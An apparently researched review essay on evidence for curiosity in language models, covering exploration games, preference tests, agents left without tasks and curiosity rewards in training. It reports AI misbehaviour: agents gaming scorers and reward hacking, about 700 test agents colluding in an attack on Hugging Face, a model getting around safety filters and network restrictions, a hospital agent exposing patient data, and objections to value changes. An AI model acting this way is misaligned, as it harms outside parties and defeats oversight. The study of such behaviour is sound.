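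In AppWorld, agents almost never used the command even though its description made clear what it did, plausibly because they thought they weren't supposed to. The prompt told them to complete tasks by themselves, writing code that interacts with the apps and not asking the user for help. A model could reasonably take this to rule out a ready-made answer. On SWE-Bench, every file name the researchers tried contained the word "solution", so the renaming test doesn't rule out this explanation there either.

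The agents could use the solutions. When the software followed a discovery with a prompt to consider whether anything seen so far might be relevant, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 53% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37% without the prompt. When the task included an instruction to find and run solution.sh, it did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of the tasks. That instruction also gave the agent permission, so the result is equally consistent with a model that normally avoids cheating. A fairer test of curiosity would include a useful clue instead of the answer, such as a colleague's note about which function causes the bug, and explicit permission for the agent to use anything it finds.

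### Broad and narrow fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Command A Reasoning on different sets of tasks to see how training affects this behaviour. One set covered many kinds of command-line work, similar to the tasks in Terminal-Bench, and another contained only AppWorld tasks. They then tested both models on new AppWorld tasks with the solution available. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs.

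| Training tasks | Used solution, one attempt | Used solution, within ten | Solved task, one attempt | Solved task, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6.3 | 41.5 | 34.5 | 69.0 |
| Narrow | 3.7 | 26.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |

The narrowly trained model did much better on a single attempt but gained less from further attempts, which suggests that it kept trying similar approaches. It was also less likely to use the solution. This difference was consistent across training runs, since the lowest rate of use within ten attempts for broad training (36.8%) was higher than the highest for narrow training (33.3%). The difference in tasks solved within ten attempts is less certain because the results of individual runs overlapped.

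These results compare only two kinds of training, so they don't show that fine-tuning reduced an earlier curiosity. The researchers report no figures for how often Command A Reasoning used the solution before they trained it on agent tasks. Training on the tasks used for testing also doesn't always reduce looking. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on bug fixes used the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the broadly trained model, although the researchers trained the bug-fixing model only once.

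How the researchers chose their training examples may also matter. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each task five times and kept only the shortest successful run. This removes most detours, such as opening files that turned out to be irrelevant. A model trained to imitate these runs therefore has few examples from which to learn the habit of looking around.

A broader explanation from Engländer and colleagues is that every command in the example runs returns roughly what the agent expected, so a model learns to look for specific information and use it, but not to notice anything else. They tried to correct this with three other kinds of examples, in which the agent made exploratory opening moves, files disappeared and came back, or the agent had to recover from bad turns. None made the model use the solutions more often.

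### Games that ask players to explore

Other studies test whether models can explore when a game requires it. Early ones, such as *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), mostly used bandit games, which work like the slot machines described earlier. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson note that early research suggested that models explore less than people, but they consider bandit games too narrow to settle the matter. Players in these games can only learn more about a few fixed options, whereas real exploration often opens up new ones.

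One study tested language models on Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Each model had 500 tries. On average, Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B 25 and GPT-4o 35. People discovered 42 in the same number of tries. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers, discovered 177.

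Pan and colleagues then looked at how the players chose elements. Players could pick elements they had rarely tried, which reduces uncertainty, or elements that could lead to many more, which the researchers call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most of the models relied almost entirely on reducing uncertainty. People used both strategies, and o1 gave more weight to empowerment than people did. A higher temperature made the other models try more new combinations, but it didn't make them choose more promising elements.

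Pan and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity, using a second network to break it down into simpler components. The component that best matched uncertainty was in layer 2, close to the one that best predicted the model's choice, while the component that best matched empowerment was in layer 72. The researchers infer that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising, which is what they mean by thinking too fast.

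They then switched off each component, much as Amayuelas and colleagues propose for testing curiosity. Without the empowerment component, empowerment influenced the model's choices even less, so the component does seem to affect them. Without the uncertainty component, most of the model's moves were invalid. That component must do something more basic than guide exploration, so the result can't show that the model has a separate signal for uncertainty.

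The game measures skill at exploring more than any wish to explore, because players are instructed to discover new elements. Its recipes are also easy to find online, so many of them may have been in o1's training data.

A low score alone doesn't show whether a model failed to find the good options or found them and didn't use them. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures the two kinds of loss separately. Of 11 models from 2024 and earlier, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than a player acting at random. Even for Mistral Large, most of the lost reward came from not using what it had found. More capable models generally explored better, so some of what looks like a lack of curiosity is probably a lack of ability.

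### Choosing what to learn

A better test of curiosity lets the player choose the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a potion-making game that 175 people had already played. Each of the six potions has a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. In each round, the player chooses ingredients for one potion and sees whether the flask fills. The potions are assigned for 12 practice rounds, and then the player chooses which potion to make in each of 144 rounds.

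The player then takes an unannounced test, making every potion four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions whose recipes the player can work out from the others. The test matters because success in the free rounds is a poor measure of learning. A player who finds one recipe and repeats it will fill nearly every flask but know only one potion in six. The human players received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so whatever they learned was largely their own choice.

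Each model played 50 games in text form, with all its earlier rounds included in its input. Centaur is a model that other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The table shows averages.

| Player | Flasks filled in free rounds (%) | Correct in surprise test (%) | Chose same potion as last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 53 |
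| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 93 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 35 |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found an easy recipe and made that potion over and over. They beat people in the free rounds but did far worse in the test. The median test score of every model except Gemini was 17%, which is what a player gets for knowing one recipe out of six.

In every game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose the first potion on the list, although it rarely managed to make it. When the researchers changed the game so that players learned acrobatic moves instead of potions, Claude's success in the free rounds rose from 7% to 45%, while the other models' success rates changed much less. Claude's failure therefore had something to do with how the task was worded. Centaur switched potions more often than people did but learned hardly anything, so frequent switching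 isn't a sign of curiosity.

Gemini learned every recipe in almost every game but filled fewer flasks than GPT-5, so it gave up some immediate success to find out more. This resembles how the monkeys gave up juice for information, if a filled flask works as a reward for the model. But Gemini may have expected the recipes to be useful, because it was told in the instructions that some potions can serve as ingredients for others. Researchers could separate these explanations with a version of the game in which knowing one recipe could never help with anything else.

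People often tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. They did this about 13 times per game on average, while even Gemini did it fewer than 4 times. The models didn't need this method to keep track of what they had tried, since their input contained every earlier round. But they still didn't adopt it when the researchers removed older rounds.

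Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut to earn reward. That seems harsh, because the instructions told the models that they were in a game about making potions, and making the same potion repeatedly fits that description. The comparison with people is more informative. Most people moved on once they had learned a recipe, but GPT-5 mostly did not. People may have been bored, wanted to know the other recipes, or suspected that a test was coming.

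### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the researchers repeated the game and told three of the models to think step by step before each choice. GPT-5 then filled 99% of its flasks, but its test score rose only from 22% to 32%, and it repeated its previous potion even more often, 98% of the time. Qwen's test score doubled to 38%, and it varied its choices more. Gemini scored 100% and spent more of the game going through the potions in turn, probably because it had found the recipes sooner and had rounds to spare. Reasoning made the models better at what they were already doing, but only Qwen clearly tried more alternatives.

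The researchers also told the models to act as university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit. This hardly changed the test scores of GPT-5 (23%) or Qwen (20%), which suggests that playing a role isn't enough to make the models explore as people do, although the prompt didn't describe the student as curious.

GPT-5.4 was the only model in the study released in 2026, and the only one to play through a web browser, as the people had. It filled 27% of its flasks, scored 18% in the test and repeated its last choice 84% of the time. Unlike GPT-5, it also tended to repeat recipes that had already failed. The result shows that a newer model can still lack this kind of exploration, but not that GPT-5.4 is less curious than GPT-5, because using a website adds difficulties of its own.

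A second game measured persistence. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched, although switching was sometimes the better choice. People tended to stick with a goal for too long, and GPT-5 did so even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. The models that kept going longest did so partly because they failed to respond to better offers, so their persistence may not be the sign of motivation that psychologists usually take it to be.

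### Questions that a conversation doesn't need

A chatbot can also look for information by asking the user. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied questions from four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it explored a topic, for example by asking why something happened, what assumptions the user was making or how another person might see it. Questions about the format of an answer, missing details of the task or whether to continue didn't count. GPT-5 mini sorted the questions, and its judgments of whether a question was curious matched those of human annotators 92% of the time.

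The study reports that 17% to 28% of questions were curious, but the total seems to include false hits, such as quiz questions and lines of dialogue that the model had written for the user. Among real questions to the user, the study's counts give 21% to 39%, depending on the collection. These figures are shares of the questions asked, so they don't measure how often the models asked questions.

The conversations mostly involved old models. In the two collections that recorded model names, 54% of GPT-4's questions were curious, compared with 48% of Claude 2's and about 20% of the smaller Llama 2's. Borah and colleagues don't treat this as a ranking, because the models talked to different users about different things. In one of the four collections, human volunteers wrote the assistant's side of the conversation. About 28% of their questions were curious, well within the range for the models,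 as one would expect if the models had learned to ask questions by imitating people.

Many of the questions that count as curious don't serve the model's own learning. A tutor who asks a student what evidence would change their mind may already know the answer. Borah and colleagues state that they measure visible behaviour and make no claim about an internal state. To find out whether a model asks in order to learn, researchers would have to check whether it stops asking once the user has provided the answer.

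The researchers also showed 50 people a set of user messages, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking about the topic. Participants were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or was working on something creative. If RLHF raters have similar preferences, the training would tend to favour direct answers over curious questions, even where the questions would have led to a better conversation.

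## What do language models do when they are free to choose?

Language models given no task tend to make one up. In one set of runs, some models designed algorithms, some ran experiments on themselves, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature. Developers who let models choose between tasks also find that the models have consistent preferences. But few of these tests gave the models anything new to learn, so the results are better evidence of what models tend to write about than of curiosity.

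### Ten cycles without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines what an agent does when nobody gives it a goal. Szeider built a program that calls the model again each time it finishes a reply, and gives it that reply as a private note to itself. The agent can save text in a memory that lasts between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who answers but never starts a conversation. Six models from four companies each had three runs of ten cycles.

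Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The table shows how many of each model's runs fell into each pattern and how many messages the model sent to the operator per run on average.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
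| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one of the project runs, o3 chose to study ant colonies. Ants leave scent trails that attract other ants, and programmers have copied this to find short routes through networks. o3 proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark routes to avoid. It wrote out the algorithm, derived equations for a simple case and produced a program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, so it worked through the code in writing and found four bugs.

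In one Gemini run, the agent experimented with predicting its own actions. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it began by reading its own notes. It called the failure a "fascinating result" and then predicted only the general type of its next action, which is easier to get right.

Claude Opus 4.1 began one run with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It applied the puzzle to itself and went on to theories of consciousness. By the last cycles it had concluded that its limited time gave its activity meaning.

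### What the set-up suggested to the agents

The prompt gave each agent no task and let it do what it wanted, but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. An agent that explores is therefore following the prompt, so the runs can't show that models explore unprompted. They do show how differently models respond to the same vague request. A useful comparison would be a prompt that describes the agent as on standby and free to do anything or nothing.

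The prompt may also have suggested topics such as identity and time, because it told the agent that it existed in cycles and had persistent memories. The operator's answers may have suggested others. In the Gemini run, the operator explained that the purpose was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free, and the agent then chose emergence as its first subject. Opus reached its conclusion about limited time after the operator mentioned being mortal.

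The three models that wrote only about themselves also sent the operator the most messages. Perhaps writing about their own situation led them to ask more questions, or perhaps the operator's answers kept them writing about it.

Three runs per model are too few to support Szeider's description of some models as deterministic. A model that chose projects 70% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about a third of the time. He also set the sampling temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike. The differences between models are harder to explain by chance. If every model picked each pattern with equal probability, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least three of the six sticking to one pattern in all their runs.

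The most serious limitation for the question of curiosity is that the agents could learn things only by thinking a problem through or asking the operator. They had no files or web pages to read and couldn't run code. Judged by how often it asked questions, o3 was the least inquisitive model, averaging less than one per run, even though its work on ants looks the most like scientific curiosity.

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text. He still considers them worth knowing because they may help predict what an agent will do when its instructions are unclear or it has finished its work.

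### How developers measure preferences

AI companies publish a system card with a new model, which describes how they tested it. In May 2025, Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the card for Claude Opus 4, because the company considers it possible that such models have interests that matter morally. Part of the assessment measures what the model chooses, so it is useful here even to readers who doubt that models have such interests.

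The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to do whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, in subject, in type and in whether they would do good or harm. Some left everything open, such as "Do anything you like." Others let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing." After 75 rounds of comparisons, each task had an Elo rating, a score that rises when the task wins a comparison and falls when it loses. In chess, where the system comes from, the ratings R translate into a probability that A beats B:

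P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A task rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of being chosen over it. These ratings only rank the tasks, so a model could dislike all of them and still have a favourite. The opt-out tasks solve this problem, because if a task is rated below the opt-out tasks' average, the model would generally rather not do it at all.

Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below that line, compared with 7.9% of the beneficial ones. Opus 4 also preferred open-ended tasks to specific ones and leaned slightly towards easier tasks. It showed no consistent preference among subjects or types of task, such as creative writing and recalling facts.

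An aversion to harm is expected in a model trained to refuse harmful requests. It functions as a preference because it directs the model's choices across many situations, but developers put it there. Anthropic suggests that the preference for open tasks may mean the model values autonomy. This preference could also follow from the one for easy tasks, because almost any reply satisfies a request to respond however you wish.

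Choosing and doing a task is better evidence of a model's motivation than the model's own rating, but the choice still depends on how the model reads two short task descriptions. Anthropic warns that many of these behaviours are sensitive to training and isn't confident that they reveal anything about the model's welfare.

### From easy tasks to puzzles

Later models chose differently. *Task Preferences* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on about 3,600 tasks. Its choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room for independent exploration. A companion page, *Model Welfare*, reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with readings from probes that detect emotion concepts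 in its internal activity. This makes it somewhat less likely that the model only talks as if it had preferences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, used a better method. The researchers wrote families of tasks that differed in only one respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. In a second test, they ranked 3,640 realistic tasks by Elo rating. The table shows some of the highest-ranked kinds of task for five models.

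| Model | Among its favourite tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Everyday emergencies, debugging to a deadline |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AI alignment and introspection, difficult debugging and proofs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Debugging to a deadline, rigorous mathematics, technical explanations |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stories, invented worlds and languages, AI introspection |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mathematics and stories under tight constraints, AI introspection |

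All five models avoided sabotage, harassment and deception. Opus 5 stood out for liking puzzles. It rated some unusual tasks much higher than earlier models had, such as writing a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself, or a history of physics in which Newton's *Principia* never appeared. Like Mythos 5, it preferred tasks that required it to produce something new and let it decide the outcome.

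A person with these tastes might well be called curious. All the models also preferred tasks of intermediate difficulty, much as Berlyne's theory and the learning-progress reward would predict. But the same preference could come from wanting to be useful, because a model can contribute little to a very easy task and will probably fail at a very hard one. To test for curiosity, the researchers could write sets of tasks that differ only in how much the model could learn from doing them. For example, the model could choose between a puzzle whose solution it already knows and an equally hard one it has never seen.

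The models' preferences also differed outside that middle range of difficulty. Mythos 5 preferred the hardest versions of tasks to the easiest, Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest, and Opus 5 had no clear preference. All three models come from the same company, within a few months of each other. If these preferences were a general result of training language models, they should vary less, so some detail of each model's training probably accounts for them.

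### Giving up helpfulness for a say

Anthropic also tested what Claude would give up for changes to its own situation. When the choice was between such a change and a benefit to users, Opus 5 chose the change 41% of the time, compared with 14% to 39% for the other models. It almost never chose a change that would cause a person more than brief annoyance.

Across models, Claude most wanted information about itself and a say in decisions that affected it. The changes it wanted most included input into its successor's development and having its notes on its own training read and considered. This resembles the monkeys' choice in the cue experiment, but the options mix learning about something with influencing it, and a model could want to be consulted without being curious. A cleaner test would offer Claude information about its training that it could never act on.

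The model's reasons also make the result harder to interpret. In 68% of the replies that chose the change, Opus 5 argued that the change would benefit users. Leaving those replies out lowered the figure from 41% to 26%. In an earlier version of the test, where the model weighed such changes against harm to users, it reasoned that it would refuse to cause harm anyway, so it could pick the change without harming users. The researchers rewrote the prompt to rule out this reasoning. The trades are still hypothetical, since no user receives a worse answer and the model doesn't get what it chose.

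### Two copies in conversation

For the Opus 4 card, Anthropic also connected two copies of the model and told them little except that they could talk about anything. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to the theme of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis (one conversation contained 2,725 spirals) or messages that stood for silence. Across 200 thirty-turn conversations, the word "consciousness" came up 96 times per conversation on average.

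Anthropic hadn't trained for this behavior, which it named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. The behavior also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The design of the conversations contributed to the drift. An Anthropic researcher explained in a thread, preserved on Thread Reader, that the automated conversations ran for a fixed number of turns. The model playing the tester had to keep talking after it finished its job, and it became more open-ended. When the copies of Opus 4 were allowed to end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual phase.

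In *Claude Finds God*, his interview with Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton describes the process as a feedback loop. Each copy's reply is the other's input, so a slight tendency to answer warmth with more warmth compounds. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, to use an invented figure, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after seven turns and more than 17 times after thirty. A small trained habit could therefore produce an extreme result without any drive towards it.

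The conversations often began with one copy saying it was curious about the other's experiences. Two copies of a model have the same weights and know the same things, so neither could teach the other much. A curious participant might have changed the subject or stopped, but the copies asked fewer questions and agreed more. They may have ended the conversations early because they had nothing left to learn, or because they were following the usual script of a polite conversation, in which people say thank you and goodbye.

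The welfare chapter of the Opus 5 card has no section on conversations between copies, so it doesn't show whether the newer model drifts in the same way. An interest in AI introspection still appears in the model's task preferences, though only three of its twenty favourite tasks involved it.

### Self-preservation

None of the agents in Szeider's runs tried to continue past the end of the session, asked for more capabilities or complained about existing in cycles. They had few means of continuing, and nobody threatened them with replacement, so this is only weak evidence against a drive to survive.

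Anthropic asked Opus 5 about its circumstances more directly, in about 25 automated interviews for each of 41 opening questions. When the model took a firm position, it usually said it wanted to be consulted or protected from abuse. It expressed little concern for its own survival. In longer interviews with researchers, it volunteered that it didn't care about reaching the end of its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in in one session.

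The same model gave different answers before post-training. It overwhelmingly said that its continued existence should depend less on whether it made money, and it frequently objected to having its values changed. These answers could easily come from human writing, including fiction about machines that want to live. Post-training either removed these attitudes or taught the model not to express them.

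In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, gave the approved answers in welfare interviews while indicating that its self-reports couldn't be trusted. The same worry appeared in 74% of Opus 5's interview responses, which noted that the model might be positive only because of training. Anthropic thinks the model may have picked up this objection from discussions of the problem in its training data.

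However, Opus 5's acceptance of being trained and modified fell from 7.4 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale during reinforcement learning. That is hard to explain if training simply rewarded the answers Anthropic would like to hear. The company doesn't know what caused the changes in the model's views, but they seemed to accompany a broader change in its tone.

Even a model that sincerely has no interest in survival may protect itself in order to finish its task, like Soares's coffee robot. Tests of behaviour therefore place a model in a situation where a harmful action would serve some purpose and record what it does. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) object that an earlier study of this kind by Anthropic relied on a few handwritten scenarios. They generated a larger set of scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful, and tested 21 models on them.

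Harmful actions were common across the models. Changing the sampling settings made little difference, so random word choice doesn't explain them. The agent's assigned persona and whether the situation was presented as real strongly influenced its behavior. Chen and colleagues attribute the harmful actions to the agents' own reasoning and values, but a value that depends so much on the persona is hard to distinguish from a script that the persona triggers. To show a drive for self-preservation in particular, a test would also have to remove the task, so that survival no longer helped the agent achieve anything else.

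### Reward-seeking

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks with an automatic scorer. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

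The agents had a practical use for the information, though the lengths they went to for it could pass for curiosity. They wanted a passing score on tasks that many of them already believed were impossible, and they wrongly thought the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. To fool the scorer, they needed to know how it worked. METR also reports that activity around the attack dropped when many runs had ended and the agents had found nothing that would help them trick the scorer. Seeking information to get a passing score explains this better than a general interest in scorers does.

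Some agents, though, took risks that could ruin their own attempts so that they could learn something for the others. Agents recruiting for these experiments often picked ones that had little time left or thought they could no longer pass. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the shared research would be useful and partly from a general inclination to help their peers.

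These runs were an evaluation, so a passing score presumably wouldn't have served as a training reward or changed any agent's weights. The agents pursued it anyway. They may have learned in training to treat passing as the goal, or they may have been following the test's instructions too single-mindedly. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

One could test whether an agent reads the scorer's code out of curiosity or to raise its score by letting it read the code only after its result is final and no other agent can use what it learns. An agent that wanted the information for the score should then lose interest. If it still read the code, and did so more often than it read familiar code of the same length, score-seeking would be a less likely explanation.

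Other evidence counts against a general drive for reward. Anthropic searched 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that Opus 5, or an earlier version of it, was hiding what it could do. An automated grader flagged 18, and in 16 of those the model had found a way to score more points but declined to use it because it considered this gaming the test or contrary to the purpose of the task. An agent that cared only about its score would have taken the points. However, the search didn't look for successful cheating, so these cases don't show how often the model turned such chances down. Training may also have rewarded honest behaviour, in which case refusing to cheat is a learned habit too.

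*Model Welfare* reports that Mythos Preview's reward hacking tended to follow internal representations of negative emotion. If those representations help cause the cheating, it may be closer to how people act when a task frustrates them than to a constant search for points. But a task that is going badly could produce both the representations and the cheating, so the order of events alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

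### Persistence at a task

Much of the behaviour that looks like a separate drive could come from trying too hard to finish a job. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of METR's investigators, suggests this in a comment on its post about the Hugging Face incident. On this view, an agent communicates with others, hides information or influences its evaluator because doing so helps it complete the task.

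Chen and colleagues give an example with the same structure. An AI agent summarises patient records in an overcrowded hospital, and a doctor is waiting for the next summary. The agent decides to send the records to an outside service because that would be faster, even though it would expose private data. It shows no sign of wanting anything except to finish the summaries.

Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 supports the same conclusion. The model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service it had no right to use. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal.

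This persistence meets part of the psychologists' description of motivation, since the agent keeps going past obstacles. But a user or a test set the goal, so the persistence shows motivation to complete an assigned task and is little evidence of what the model would pursue without one. Szeider's runs had no assigned goal, and there o3 and GPT-5 kept up projects for ten cycles. The program helped by giving each agent its own plan as the next input. If it had deleted the plan after every cycle, an agent that returned to the same project would have shown a more lasting interest.

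Persistence also depends on whether stopping is an option. The copies of Opus 4 talked for thirty turns when they had to and for about seven when they could leave. If a model can't stop, the number of steps it takes may therefore reflect the length of the experiment rather than the model's persistence.

OpenAI called the main model in the July incident a "highly-persistent internal model", which shows that the company had noticed its persistence but not where that persistence came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to check whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened such misbehaviour. For persistence, they could compare saved versions of a model from before and after a run that rewarded agents for eventually solving very hard tasks. If only the later version kept working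 on impossible tasks, the run would be the likely source, and researchers could then test whether the habit continues when the model has no task.

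## Can training make a language model more curious?

Developers can add a curiosity reward to a language model's training, as engineers did for game-playing agents. Since 2025, several teams have reported that this makes a model's answers more varied or more often correct. Neither result shows that the model has become more inclined to find things out. To show that, a study would need to test whether the model still chooses actions in order to learn from them once the reward is gone, and none of the studies described here tests this directly.

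In a video game, the agent acts and the game determines what happens next. When a language model solves a maths problem, each token it picks is added to the text, and the model gets no outside feedback until a checker scores the finished answer. This difference affects all these methods, because designers have to decide what counts as new in a text that the model wrote itself. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats this as an open question.

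### A curiosity reward in RLHF

RLHF tends to make a model's replies to the same request more alike, which is a drawback for tasks such as writing stories. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to prevent this with a method they call CD-RLHF. It adapts the curiosity module that Pathak and colleagues built for Doom and Mario. The reward is

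r = R − β × D + η × r_curiosity

where R is the score from the network that predicts human preferences, and D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those it had before RLHF. Subtracting D keeps the model close to its starting point. The weights β and η are the designers' choice.

To compute the curiosity term, a small network takes the language model's internal representation of the text so far, together with the next token, and predicts the representation of the longer text. The reward is half the distance between prediction and result:

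r_curiosity = ½ × ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖

The model gets no reward for picking its most probable token, so only about a fifth of the tokens can earn one. If the model keeps repeating a phrase, the small network learns to predict it and the reward for that phrase shrinks.

The researchers trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and to follow general instructions. The table shows the results for summaries. Variety is the share of distinct word sequences among ten replies to the same request.

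| Model | Variety before RLHF | Variety after RLHF | Variety after CD-RLHF | Preference score, RLHF | Preference score, CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

CD-RLHF prevented between 8% and 51% of the loss in variety, depending on the model, and didn't lower the preference score. A simpler method, which directly rewards replies for differing from one another, preserved less variety in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma 7B, it preserved slightly more (0.145 against 0.136) but lowered the preference score to 1.87.

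When the researchers increased the curiosity reward by making every token of Gemma 2B's summaries eligible for it, variety stayed about the same and the preference score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

### Rewarding unusual mistakes

In RLVR, the difficulty is that a model may never solve the hardest problems and so has no success to learn from. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the others:

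advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, deal with this by rewarding wrong answers for being unusual. Their method, which appears in the literature as both i-MENTOR and IMAGINE, applies random network distillation to complete answers, so a small network's prediction error measures how unusual each answer is. For wrong answers, the algorithm then uses

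new advantage = advantage + (squared error / its typical spread)

A group without a single right answer now teaches the model something, because training pushes it towards the mistakes it hasn't made before.

The formula can also strengthen a mistake even when a right answer is available. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.58. A wrong answer with a novelty reward above 0.58 then has a positive advantage overall, so training makes it more likely. The novelty reward shrinks if the model keeps making the same mistake, which limits this effect.

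The team first tried rewarding novelty after every token, but this made the model much worse. The small network received far more short texts than long ones, because every answer has a beginning but only long answers continue far beyond it.

With Qwen2.5 3B, the novelty reward raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 80.8% to 82.5%. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4% on the harder version and from 67.1% to 71.3% on the easier one. The improvement was largest where the model failed most often, as one would expect from a reward for wrong answers. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% relative improvement on AIME 2024, a competition test, but it has only 30 problems, and the rise from 30% to 36.7% means the model solved two more of them.

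The researchers show that the small network's error fell more slowly with the novelty reward than without it, and they take this as evidence that the model explored more. But they had trained the model to make that error large, so a measure of variety not used in training would be more convincing.

### Perplexity and disagreement

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often a model had given similar answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and sorted the embeddings into cells. Most answers fell in the same cell or its neighbours, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. *ExTra* (2026) still uses embeddings, and rewards an answer according to the distance between them.

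CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses two other signals. The simpler one is how improbable the model's answer was according to the model itself:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

Here T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. B is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. B is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

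Gibberish is improbable too, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently. CDE therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, α × B )

The designers choose κ, which sets the cap, and the weights ω and α. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1 before the bonus, the cap is one half, and both weights are 1. A right answer then earns 1.1 if B is 0.1 and 1.4 if B is 0.4. For the same two values of B, a wrong answer earns −0.9 and −0.6. Unusual right answers therefore earn more than predictable ones, and confident mistakes are penalised more than hesitant ones.

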